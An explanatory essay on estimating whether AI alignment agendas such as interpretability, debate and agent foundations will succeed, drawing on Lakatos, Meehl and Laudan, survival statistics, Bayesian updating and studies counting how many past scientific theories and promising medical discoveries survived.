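# Forecasting the Fates of Alignment Research Agendas from the Record of Past Research Programs

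## Research programs, their possible fates, and how base rates are used

A research program is a line of work in which researchers share a central claim or method and keep it while they revise the rest. Newtonian mechanics and early cell theory were research programs. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or to check that they do. It consists of several such programs, which people in the field usually call agendas. Nobody yet knows which current agendas will succeed. One way to make an informed guess is to count how often older research programs ended in each way and identify the early signs that came before each ending.

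The idea of a research program comes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos noticed that scientists often keep a theory after one of its predictions fails, and that they are often right to. Astronomers knew for decades that Newton's laws did not fully account for Mercury's orbit, but they kept those laws until Einstein offered something better. So Lakatos judged research programs, which are sequences of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. Researchers protect the core with a "protective belt" of further assumptions, which they may change when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its expected path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and looks for an unseen body pulling on the planet. This is logically permissible because a failed prediction shows only that at least one of the claims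 or assumptions behind it is wrong. Lakatos and the psychologist Paul Meehl both tried to work out when researchers have defended a hard core for too long. Anyone who only wants to count outcomes can use the hard core more simply, by recording whether it held up.

### Three alignment agendas

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes its main approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. The hard core is clearest in three claims that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents as deliberately speculative: networks consist of understandable "features", features connect into "circuits" that carry out readable algorithms, and similar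 features and circuits turn up in different networks.

Debate is a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates it with a question about where to go on vacation. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks, and they continue until the human judge can tell who is right. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

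Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, agency and reasoning are. Standard models treat an agent as separate from its environment, but a real AI system is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that follow. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) states the agenda's central claim, which is that certain theoretical insights must come before building a system whose mistakes can cost lives. Soares and Fallenstein compare the task to computer chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere mechanism could play chess, and in 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution in terms of trees of moves. Soares and Fallenstein want an equivalent description for general intelligence.

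The agendas behave like research programs in Lakatos's sense, as interpretability has already shown. Some early work studied neurons one at a time. Then researchers found neurons that respond to several different things, such as one in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They kept the idea that networks have understandable parts but began looking for those parts in combinations of neurons. A Newtonian does much the same when a planet strays from its predicted orbit, keeping the law of gravity and looking for an unseen planet that would explain the deviation.

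### How programs end

Six labels cover the possibilities.

- Confirmed: the central claim held up, or people use the method for the purpose its inventors proposed. Copernicus's claim that the earth circles the sun implied that nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year, and in 1838 astronomers at last measured the shift.
- Refuted: a proof or a decisive test showed that the central claim fails. Theodor Schwann held in 1839 that cells form much as crystals do, and biologists found that they do not.
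- Absorbed: useful parts live on in other work, without the program's name or its original aim. Lord Kelvin thought atoms were knotted vortices in the ether; physicists dropped the idea, and mathematicians kept the study of knots that it had prompted.
- Dissolved: people stopped working on it without a decisive result. Clark Hull's attempt to derive animal learning from a set of formal postulates lost its following among psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s, though no single experiment had sunk it.
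- Dormant: researchers nearly abandoned it for years and later revived it. Microscopes, as Olah and colleagues tell the story, languished as a scientific tool for around fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one.
- Live: people still pursue it, so nobody knows its fate. Debate is an example. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes it and calls for experiments to find out whether human judges are capable enough for it to help.

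Applying the labels takes some judgment. Besides claiming that cells form much as crystals do, Schwann made two other claims about cells, including that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and both survive in modern biology. A historian who treats the crystal claim as central will label Schwann's cell theory "refuted", while most biologists would call it one of the great successes. The safest rule is to take the central claim from what the founders wrote before anyone knew the result.

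Labels also need dates, because a program's standing can change. When Halley's comet returned as predicted in 1758, Newtonian mechanics looked about as well confirmed as a theory can be, yet Einstein's later replaced it. The failure to detect any shift in the stars as the Earth moves counted against Copernicus for nearly three centuries, although astronomers accepted the sun-centered view long before they could measure that shift. A dormant program also looks the same as a dissolved one until someone revives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lakatos often insisted that declining programs can recover, so any list of dissolved programs probably includes a few that are only dormant.

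### True theories and working methods

"Confirmed" has two meanings in the list above because research programs produce both theories and engineering methods. It means that a theory is true, whether or not anyone has a use for it, or that a method works, even if its inventors were wrong about why. Alignment agendas usually contain both, which makes it easy to mistake success in one for success in the other.

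Debate is the clearest case. Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about an idealized version of the game, in which the human judge is replaced by an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Such a judge can solve the problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are easy to verify, by checking a single uncontested answer. By judging a debate between perfect players, it can solve everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most theorists believe, much more.

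A short debate can settle a large question because it follows one line of argument instead of the whole tree of possible arguments. Suppose one debater states how many primes there are below some enormous number. If the total is wrong, the debater's count for the lower or upper half of the range must also be wrong, and the opponent points to that half. They keep halving the range until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

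The theorem is true, but it doesn't establish that human judges can follow real debates. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy and call their central claim an empirical matter in any particular setting. Debate could fail completely as a training method even though the theorem is true. "Confirmed" should therefore mean that developers use debate to train or check AI systems on questions the judge could not have settled alone.

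Interpretability can also be judged by whether its claims are true and by whether they are useful. Olah and colleagues wanted the field to meet the standard of natural science, under which a claim about a circuit is true or false, and someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding by what people can do with it, such as predicting a network's behavior on arbitrary inputs or controlling it more precisely. By that definition, the field had "considerable distance to cover" in early 2025. It had seen only limited use outside research, according to *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey from November 2025. The agenda might miss its aim even if features and circuits are real.

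Agent foundations is harder to place because its central claim is that a theory of agency has to come before safe systems. Even an elegant theory would not confirm this unless the people who build safe systems turned out to need it. A safe system built without the theory would count heavily against the claim. But Soares and Fallenstein argue that good behavior in even extensive tests does not justify confidence in a system smarter than its makers, so a defender could always reply that nobody knows the system is safe. A clean refutation therefore seems unlikely. If the agenda fails, it will more probably dissolve, or other fields will absorb its parts.

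### Reference classes and base rates

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who plan a project tend to underestimate its cost, duration and risks, largely because they think about the details of their own plan and neglect how similar plans turned out. The remedy is to start from a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. The share of that class with a given outcome is the base rate. If 10 of 40 comparable programs ended in confirmation, the base rate of confirmation is 25%, and a forecaster who knew nothing else about a new program would start there.

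Choosing a base rate is difficult because every case belongs to many classes. An insurer estimating the chance that a certain plane will crash can look at all aircraft, planes of the same make, or one airline's fleet over the past ten years, and will get a different figure each time. Debate can likewise be classed as a machine learning method, a safety proposal, or an idea supported by a theorem. The members of a narrower class resemble the new case more closely, but there are fewer of them, and finding no successes among three examples does not justify forecasting a zero chance of success. One old remedy, Laplace's rule, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count.

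Whichever class a forecaster picks, its membership may already be skewed by survivorship bias, the error of counting only cases that lasted long enough to be recorded. Olah and colleagues open their essay with times when science "zoomed in." Microscopes led to cell biology and X-ray crystallography to the structure of DNA, and the essay also mentions atomic theory and subatomic particles. These examples show that a finer view can create a new science, but not how often it does, because nobody compiles lists of the instruments and close-up views that led nowhere. Programs that dissolve are the most likely to be missing from the record, so base rates of success taken from famous cases will nearly always be too high.

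### Why live programs are incomplete observations

Programs that are still running have neither failed nor delivered, so counting them as successes or as failures makes the record look too good or too bad. Leaving them out also distorts the record, because finished programs over-represent outcomes that tend to happen quickly.

Medical statisticians meet the same difficulty whenever a study ends before every patient has relapsed or died. They call such an observation "censored". Dudley, Wickham and Coombs (2016), in *An Introduction to Survival Statistics*, list the usual reasons for censoring, including that too little time has passed, and note that other disciplines use the same methods. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, cite a lung cancer trial in which 81% of patients relapsed after radiotherapy alone and 69% after radiotherapy with chemotherapy. They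 warn that comparing these percentages can mislead, because the figures omit how long each patient stayed well first. The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each patient only for as long as doctors followed that patient.

An invented example shows how this works for research programs. Of ten programs, two dissolve within ten years of their founding, four are exactly ten years old today and still active, and four are older. One of the older four dissolves in its second decade, and the other three reach their twentieth year. The chance of lasting the first decade is 8 in 10. Only the four older programs provide evidence about the second decade, and three of them survived it. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.75 gives a 60% chance of lasting twenty years, and so a 40% chance of dissolving by then. A forecaster who counted the active programs as successes would have put the chance of dissolving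 at 30%, and one who dropped them would have put it at 100%.

The calculation assumes that the young programs will fare as the old ones did. Dudley and colleagues state the equivalent assumption for patients, that those who enter a study late have the same prospects as those who enter early. The assumption is doubtful for research, because an alignment agenda founded in 2018 in a small, fast-growing field may not have the same prospects as a psychology program founded in 1930, and no formula will correct for the difference.

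### Updating a base rate

A base rate is only a starting point, and evidence about the particular program should move it. The tool for moving it is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. As Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, puts it, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a sign appears before one outcome than before the alternative.

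In a made-up example, suppose that 10 of 40 finished programs ended in confirmation, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. Suppose also that independent groups took up the work within five years in 6 of the 10 confirmed programs (60%) and 6 of the other 30 (20%). The likelihood ratio for this early sign is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives even odds for a new program that shows the sign, so its chance of confirmation rises from 25% to 50%. A direct count gives the same answer, since 6 of the 12 programs that showed the sign ended in confirmation. The sign was absent in 40% of the confirmed programs and 80% of the others, a ratio of one half, so a new program without it has odds of 1 to 6, or about a 14% chance of confirmation. In practice, the likelihood ratios are the hardest part to get, because few people have recorded early signs for failures as carefully as for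 successes.

Five signals seem worth looking for in an alignment agenda, and each comes from a different kind of evidence. The experimental record shows whether advance predictions came true. Comparing members' stated goals at different dates shows whether they narrowed those goals after a failure. Benchmark results, preferably from people with no stake in the outcome, show how the agenda's methods compare with simpler ones on the real task. Publication and citation data show whether the work has spread beyond the founding group. Grants, job changes and public statements show what founders and funders do, and a decision to stop can be especially informative when the person had strong reasons to continue.

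A forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signals only if the signals are independent given the outcome, and often they are not. New groups tend to join a program when funders are paying for it, so a forecaster who treats adoption by many groups and generous funding as separate signals may count the same evidence twice.

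## Theories of how to tell a failing research program from a sound one

All research programs, including those that later succeed, make some predictions that fail, so the number of failures is a poor guide to a program's prospects. Lakatos instead asked whether the changes researchers make to the protective belt after a failure lead to anything new.

### Progressive and degenerating programs

Lakatos called a program progressive if each new version of its theory predicts something that earlier versions, rival programs and common opinion do not, and at least some of those predictions come true. Otherwise the program is degenerating. By this standard, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a program can make progress even if every theory it produces turns out to be false.

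Einstein's program was one of Lakatos's examples of progress. It implied that the apparent distance between two stars would change when the sun was near them in the sky, which astronomers could check during an eclipse but had never thought to look for. Marxism was his standard example of degeneration. Marxists had predicted that the working class would grow poorer, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrial country, and that socialist states would have no conflicts of interest with each other. When these predictions failed, Marxists explained each failure only after the event, and their explanations led to no new successful predictions.

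The demand for new facts was too strict. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it, so the explanation earned no credit under the original rule, although most physicists thought it deserved a great deal. Lakatos accepted an amendment from his student Elie Zahar that a known fact also counts if no rival predicts it and the program's founders did not design the hard core to explain it. Einstein had built general relativity to solve other problems, and Mercury's orbit followed from the mathematics. The amended rule is fairer but harder to apply, because a historian can look up the date of a prediction more easily than the purpose of a theory. Statisticians apply the same idea mechanically by testing a model only on data not used to choose it. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) traces that practice to work on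 cross-validation in 1974.

### Feyerabend's objection

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that Lakatos's rule was either harmful or empty. If scientists had to leave degenerating programs and funders had to stop paying for them, the rule would end programs that were about to recover, the way research on neural networks recovered after most of the field had given up on it. Feyerabend compared a version that required nothing of anyone to a state whose police may call people criminals but can never arrest them.

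Lakatos replied that the rule is for appraisal and gives no advice, so researchers may stay with a degenerating program as long as they admit its failures. This reply accepts the second half of Feyerabend's dilemma without explaining why the rule is still worth having. Feyerabend sent Lakatos drafts of the argument during the last six years of Lakatos's life, but the Stanford Encyclopedia finds no counterargument in the surviving letters and describes the problem as still open.

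An example from Lakatos's own circle is awkward for his theory. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ formed a degenerating program, at least compared with the rival hereditary program. In 1987 James Flynn reported massive gains in IQ from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain these gains, since the higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers, and the environmental program took the lead.

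Feyerabend's objection that degenerating programs sometimes recover is strong against a rule for when to quit, but much weaker against a forecast, because a forecaster needs to know only how often they recover. If one in twenty recovers while half of progressive programs succeed, the label "degenerating" is strong evidence that a program will fail. The label doesn't help predict a program's fate if the two rates are about equal, and neither Lakatos nor Feyerabend counted how often either kind of program succeeded.

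### Accepting a program and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan judges a research program by the problems it solves, which removes part of the difficulty of deciding when to quit. The appraiser weighs solved empirical problems by importance, then subtracts for remaining anomalies and for conceptual problems the program creates, such as internal contradictions or conflicts with well-supported theories elsewhere. Explaining a familiar fact can count as much as predicting a new one.

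Laudan then distinguished accepting a program from pursuing it, two decisions that Lakatos and Feyerabend had tended to treat as one. Accepting a program means treating its claims as if they were true, which should depend on its total record. Pursuing it means working on it, which can depend on how fast it has recently been solving problems. In the early nineteenth century, Dalton's atomic theory had solved few problems overall, but it was solving them quickly enough to deserve chemists' attention. A chemist could reasonably rely on an older theory in the laboratory while also working on Dalton's.

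The distinction matters when interpreting grants. A foundation that funds an alignment agenda has decided that the agenda is worth pursuing, perhaps because success would be valuable even if it is unlikely. The grant is weaker evidence that the agenda's central claim is true. Laudan's measure is also hard to apply, because somebody has to decide what counts as one problem and how much it matters. A careless count will make a program look productive if it invents small puzzles and solves them.

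### Theories that fade away

Lakatos took most of his scientific cases from physics and astronomy. Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, saw a different pattern in his own field. Meehl (1978) argued in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* that theories in the developed sciences tend either to become part of established knowledge or to break down when facts keep contradicting them. In "soft" psychology, which includes clinical, social and personality psychology, most theories do neither. Researchers greet a theory with enthusiasm and apply it widely. When negative and inconsistent results come in, defenders make excuses for them, and the program eventually dissolves as people lose interest and work on something else.

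Meehl's first example was "level of aspiration", the idea that what people demand of themselves explains a great deal about them. Around 1940, almost every issue of a psychology journal had an article on it. By the 1970s, some general textbooks gave it a couple of sentences and others omitted it, although nobody had shown it to be wrong. A later example was the "risky shift", the claim that groups take more risks than individuals. Dorwin Cartwright reviewed 196 papers on it from the 1960s and concluded that psychologists still did not know how real groups compared with individuals. Meehl's claim that most such theories fade was an impression formed over decades of reading journals, and he gave no percentage.

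Meehl (1990) explained in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* that evidence in soft psychology rarely settles whether a theory is right, because a typical theory predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Almost any two groups differ at least slightly, so with a large enough sample a worthless theory has roughly an even chance of passing. Better measurement makes such a test easier to pass, whereas in physics it makes a test harder to pass because theories there predict particular numbers.

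Failed predictions are just as hard to interpret. Meehl imagines an experiment on whether stress affects introverts' need for company differently from extraverts'. The experimenter stresses students by falsely telling them they failed an exam, then measures their need for company from stories they make up about pictures. If the prediction fails, the theory may be wrong. But perhaps the stories don't measure the need for company, or perhaps the best students didn't believe the grade and got angry. Meehl lists ten complications of this general kind. About half make good theories look bad, and most of the others make bad theories look good. If a program's tests provide little evidence for or against it, the program will probably end when its researchers lose interest.

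### Sampling past theories at random

Lakatos recognized a gap in this way of judging science, since agreeing on which programs were progressive would not show that those programs were closer to the truth. He urged Karl Popper, whose philosophy had the same gap, to fill it with a conjecture about which signs accompany the growth of knowledge. In *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992), Meehl proposed to test such conjectures the way an insurer tests beliefs about risk. Researchers would draw a random sample of past theories, score each theory's early features, and find out which features predicted long-term survival.

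*Using Meta-Scientific Studies to Clarify or Resolve Questions* (Faust and Meehl, 2002) gives the clearest argument for sampling historical episodes. Good scientific methods tend to work, but they sometimes fail and bad ones sometimes succeed, so history contains many examples of every combination of method and result. Historians have tens of thousands of episodes to choose from, so even a method that works 1% of the time will have hundreds of successes, enough for a philosopher who favors it to fill a book. Popper collected examples of theories that scientists dropped soon after a clear refutation, but these show only that this sometimes happens, which hardly anyone had denied.

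Counting successes without counting attempts can make the worse of two methods look better. Suppose scientists try one method 10,000 times and it works 2% of the time, while they try another 1,000 times and it works 5% of the time. The first method has 200 successes and the second has 50, so a historian who counts only successes would favor the less reliable method.

Meehl wanted historians to keep using case studies. They are a good source of ideas, and a few cases can refute a claim that something always holds. For example, some psychologists had defined anxiety as a learned part of the response to pain. Doctors then refuted this definition by describing children who had been unable to feel pain from birth and who still feared strangers and got stage fright. But most claims about how science works concern how often something happens. Faust and Meehl found that all fifteen hypotheses about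 successor theories that Laudan and colleagues had compiled in 1986 used a word such as "seldom" or "always".

Even with a good sample, a forecaster would still have to combine the features, which people do badly. Faust and Meehl cite a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors rated biopsy slides on several signs of disease and also rated overall severity. The overall ratings were unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that combined some of the doctors' ratings of the separate signs predicted survival with modest accuracy. The doctors had noticed useful signs but combined them badly, so anyone forecasting a research program should probably score each sign separately before forming an overall opinion.

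Both papers advise researchers to sample small theories. The theories of Newton, Darwin and Einstein are too few and too unusual to represent science, whereas there are hundreds of small theories about digestion alone and thousands about human genetic mutations. Meehl suggests theories about the ring structure of benzene, how chlorophyll works and how tuberculosis is transmitted, among others. To build a sample, a researcher would start from the standard textbooks and treatises in a field and discard theories that died too soon to attract many experiments. Discarding them is convenient, but it brings back survivorship bias by excluding programs that collapsed within a few years. Those programs are of particular interest to anyone judging an alignment agenda that is only a few years old.

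The researcher would count the experiments done on each abandoned theory before nearly everyone gave it up, then use the theory's score at the halfway point, which Meehl calls its half-life. Winners would be theories that textbooks had presented as plain fact for fifty years or more. A standard statistical method would then find the feature weights that best separate winners from losers. The half-life is useful for studying abandoned theories, but nobody can calculate it for a current one, so a forecaster would need scores from a fixed early stage, which Meehl also suggested collecting.

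### An index of risky prediction

Meehl named four features to begin with: how precise and accurate a theory's numerical predictions are, whether it predicts the shape of the relationship between two quantities, how varied its applications are, and how well it connects with theories at other levels, as genetics connects with chemistry. The first has a simple formula, which Faust and Meehl describe in words:

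index = 1 − (error ÷ range of possible outcomes)

Suppose two theories each predict a temperature and each miss by 5 degrees. One predicts the temperature of a heated office, which could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 25 °C, a range of 10 degrees. Its index is 1 − 5/10, or 0.5. The other predicts the melting point of a new compound, which could have been anywhere from 0 to 1,000 °C. Its index is 1 − 5/1,000, or 0.995. Anyone could get within 5 degrees of the office temperature by guessing the middle of the range. Getting that close to the melting point would be what Meehl, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, called a "damn strange coincidence" unless the theory had got something right.

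Meehl's 1992 version also covers theories that predict an interval instead of a single value:

index = (1 − I/S) × (1 − D/S)

Here I is the width of the interval the theory allows, S is the range of possible outcomes, and D is how far the observation falls outside the interval. A theory that correctly predicts a melting point between 0 and 900 °C scores only 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. A theory that predicts only the direction of a difference allows about half of the possible results, so it cannot score above about 0.5, however often it is right. A theory's overall score is its average over all the studies that test it.

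The index has two weaknesses. One is that someone has to choose the range. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* lists some ways to do this, such as by the ends of a measuring scale, physical limits or background knowledge. The choice can change the score a great deal. If the theory's defender insists that the office could have been anywhere from −10 to 40 °C, the same 5-degree miss scores 0.9 instead of 0.5. Researchers therefore have to set the range before they see the result.

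The formula's other weakness is that it rewards boldness more than accuracy. *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences* (Hogarty, 2000) found in simulations that a prediction's precision affected the index far more than its accuracy did. In the melting-point example, a theory that names an exact temperature and misses by 400 degrees scores 0.6, six times as much as the vague theory that was right. A forecaster who used the index would do well to list hits and misses alongside it.

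Meehl expected faults like these and wanted people to judge the index by whether it worked. He said he would abandon it if a dozen theories from fields such as geology, genetics and psychology showed a negligible correlation between their scores over time and their survival in textbooks. This commitment is admirably definite, but with only twelve theories, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.6. Meehl was much less willing to give up the broader idea that the study of science should be statistical. Lakatos would have called that idea part of the program's hard core, and the index part of its protective belt.

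### Whether anyone has carried out the program

Nobody appears to have run Meehl's test. Three years after the joint paper, Faust still counted the approach among Meehl's "potential contributions" in *Why Paul Meehl will revolutionize the philosophy of science* (2005). Faust and Meehl had pointed to the historian Frank Sulloway as proof that one determined person could assemble the data. But Sulloway studied how traits such as age, religion and birth order predicted which scientists were quick to accept new theories, and did not score the theories themselves. Philosophers have since drawn random samples of past theories to see how many survived, without testing whether an early score would have predicted which ones did.

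Recent work does more to score theories than to track whether they survive. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* proposes measures of how completely a theory accounts for behavior and how much it rules out, and argues that theories proliferate in economics partly because there is no common way to score them. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) had language models write theories from what researchers knew up to June 2025, then checked the predictions against papers from the next six months, a far shorter period than Meehl's fifty years in the textbooks. In one comparison, the new papers supported 61% of the testable predictions from theories that drew on published literature, and 34% of those from theories that drew only on the model's memory.

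The record contains no measured likelihood ratio for a good score on risky prediction. Philosophers have given reasons to think the ratio should be well above 1, but any particular figure is a judgment.

### Two early signs

Two of the five signals for alignment agendas come from this literature. One is whether the agenda's advance predictions come true. Lakatos's examples and Meehl's index support this signal, and *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing* (2025) adds a formal argument by modeling good and bad theorists who look for patterns in data. A bad theorist who sees the data first can pick whichever idea happens to fit best, and the result may look as impressive as a good theorist's. If both have to announce their ideas before seeing the data, the bad theorist can no longer do this, and tests of those ideas begin to distinguish the two.

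A forecaster should record the predictions that a program's members published before the result, along with the range of outcomes that seemed possible at the time. It also helps to note whether a rival approach predicted the same thing. An interpretability team risks almost nothing by predicting that a change to one circuit will alter a model's answers somehow, and much more by predicting which answers will change and by how much. The forecaster should also record failed predictions, since a program that makes enough bold predictions will eventually get one right.

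The other signal is whether members narrow their goals after a failure. It comes from Lakatos's criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how evidence can partly confirm scientific theories. Each subproblem Carnap solved raised others, and he solved enough of them for the work to look healthy. By the end he was writing technical papers about drawing colored balls from an urn. Lakatos called this a degenerating problem-shift, because Carnap was now mostly solving problems that his own program had created, and they mattered less than the original one. This is a partisan's account, since Lakatos was Popper's colleague and most philosophers at the time thought Carnap had the better of his argument with Popper. The pattern is still worth checking for, especially since a program can show it while its output of papers is rising.

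A change of goal is not always a bad sign. Lakatos accepted that a program might solve a different problem from the one it started with, provided the new problem was at least as important. Researchers may also narrow a goal because they have learned which part of it is feasible. A forecaster therefore needs a dated record of what the founders originally promised, which result fell short, and what members promised afterward. If the later goal is smaller and nobody is still working toward the original one, the change is a warning sign, even if the program is meeting its new goal.

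## Counting what became of past theories and promising discoveries

Nobody has carried out Meehl's plan to score a random sample of past theories, but several researchers have done the easier job of counting how many ideas survived. A philosopher who drew scientific ideas at random from reference books found that scientists still accept 80% of them. Medical researchers who followed promising discoveries from old journals for about twenty years found that 5% had become licensed treatments. Anyone forecasting the fate of a new research program needs to know which of these rates to start from.

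### Laudan's list

Philosophers began counting discarded theories because they disagreed about whether today's theories are true. According to an argument called the pessimistic induction, most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so most current ones probably will too. The usual evidence is a list that Laudan published in 1981, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reproduces. The dozen or so theories on it all explained observations well for a time. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humors of early medicine, phlogiston (which chemists thought burning materials gave off), caloric (a fluid that physicists once thought was heat) and the ether that supposedly carried light.

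Laudan added that for every highly successful past theory whose basic entities still seem real, one could find half a dozen successful theories whose entities do not. Taken literally, this is a survival rate of one in seven, but Laudan estimated the ratio offhand rather than counting. His list cannot show how often successful theories turn out to be false, because he chose only theories that were both.

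The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, objects that the list is also very old. Scientists gave up every theory on it more than a century ago, when science was tiny by today's standards. Fahrbach measures the amount of scientific work by the number of journal articles. About 3 million appeared up to 1915, out of 60 to 80 million by 2010, so Laudan's examples come from at most the first 5% of all scientific work. The growth rate gives much the same answer. If the yearly number of articles keeps doubling at a steady pace, then

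share of all articles that appeared in the last n doubling periods = 1 − 1/2ⁿ

With a doubling time of 20 years, the total number of articles quadruples from 1970 to 2010, so 75% of all articles published by 2010 date from those forty years.

Fahrbach then considers the most successful theories of the last 50 to 80 years, such as evolution and the theory that bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases, and finds almost none that scientists have abandoned. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because a theory in serious trouble would no longer count as one of the most successful. Fahrbach admits that the phrase is vague and that recent science has also produced plenty of refutations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the philosopher Brad Wray's reply that scientists in 1890 or 1950 could have pointed to the growth of science in the same way and wrongly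 concluded that their own theories were safe.

Even if Laudan's ratio were right, a theory's success could still be good evidence that it is true. In an example from the Encyclopedia, 1 theory in 50 is true, and all true theories are successful, as are 5% of false ones. Success is then 20 times as common among true theories as among false ones. The prior odds that a theory is true are 1 to 49, so the posterior odds are 20 to 49, and success raises the probability from 2% to about 29%. Most successful theories in this example are still false because true theories are rare.

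### A random draw from reference books

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi tried to replace hand-picked examples with random samples. In a first attempt in 2013, Mizrahi collected 124 instances of the word "theory" from reference works and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72% of the sampled theories, had abandoned 15% and were debating the rest.

Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* (2016), repeated the exercise with posits, the things that theories say exist. He searched a dictionary of chemistry, a dictionary of physics and a companion to the history of science for "theory", "entity" and "posit", which produced 1,046 entries, and picked 40 at random. He classed 32 as accepted, 3 as abandoned (ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and 5 as debated (preons, supermembranes, superstrings, the multiverse and jumping genes). If the 40 entries were independent,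 the true share of accepted posits in these books would probably be between about 65% and 90%.

The random draw kept Mizrahi's preferences out of the sample, but not those of the books' editors. Modern chemistry dictionaries are mostly for readers who want to understand modern chemistry. Mizrahi points out that the dictionaries also cover discarded ideas and that the historical companion goes back to the Renaissance. But the discarded ideas with entries tend to be famous ones, like phlogiston. An idea that a few laboratories pursued for ten years and then dropped will rarely have an entry.

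Many of the entries are also nothing like research programs. The accepted posits include ionization energy, the energy needed to remove an electron from an atom, and it's hard to imagine what would make chemists abandon it. A successful theory also adds many related terms to a dictionary. Six of the 32 accepted posits are ions or concern them: ion, ion pair, radical ion, counterions, ion atmosphere and ionization energy. Counting these as one would lower the accepted share only slightly, to 27 of 35, or 77%. But this overlap means the sample has far fewer than 40 independent cases, so the range of 65% to 90% is too narrow.

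At least two of the labels look wrong. Jumping genes, which are stretches of DNA that move around the genome, are well established, and Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. Epigenesis is the idea that an embryo forms its parts gradually instead of growing from a complete miniature, which is broadly what biologists now believe. Moving both to the accepted group would raise its share to 85% and make Mizrahi's result more optimistic. But with only eight entries outside the accepted group, two doubtful labels are enough to make the abandonment rate unreliable.

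Mizrahi also searched recent life sciences journals for the word "posit". Fifty results turned up 32 current posits, which Mizrahi compares with the 12 abandoned ones on Laudan's list. This comparison shows very little, because biologists writing between 1982 and 2016 naturally mentioned things they believed in, and the length of Laudan's list depended on when Laudan stopped writing.

Another problem is that Mizrahi and Fahrbach both count a theory as a survivor if scientists accept it today, however recent it is. By Mizrahi's dates, phlogiston lasted from about 1703 to 1780 and caloric from about 1783 to 1850, so a false theory from the 1980s could easily still be in the textbooks. Recent survivors are censored cases, meaning that they haven't been observed for long enough to call them permanent successes.

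### Following promises forward

The alternative is to pick ideas when they are new and find out what happened to them. This works best within a single field. Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* (2014), argues that a failure rate for all of science combines centuries in which scientists used very different methods. Such a rate also doesn't account for how rejecting a wrong theory can bring scientists closer to the right one. If the detective Hercule Poirot clears five suspects, the remaining suspects become more likely to be guilty, so he should not conclude that nobody did it.

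Ruhmkorff prefers rates like one that the epidemiologist John Ioannidis calculated in 2005 for 45 highly cited medical findings. Later and stronger studies contradicted 16% of them and found that another 16% had claimed at least twice the real effect. Nobody had properly retested 24%, and 41% of the rest failed in one of these two ways. A rate of this kind has a clear denominator, though it can depend on the order in which studies appear. If a first study finds that a drug cuts cholesterol by 65% and a second finds 10%, the first counts as a failure, but if the same results arrive in the opposite order, the first study counts as a success.

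Those findings had already been through studies in people and become famous. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, started much earlier in the process. They collected 101 articles from six major basic science journals, published between 1979 and 1983, whose authors clearly stated that their work promised a new therapy or preventive. By October 2002:

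- 27 had led to at least one published randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment;
- 19 had at least one trial with a favorable result;
- 5 had a license for clinical use;
- 1 was in extensive use for its licensed purpose.

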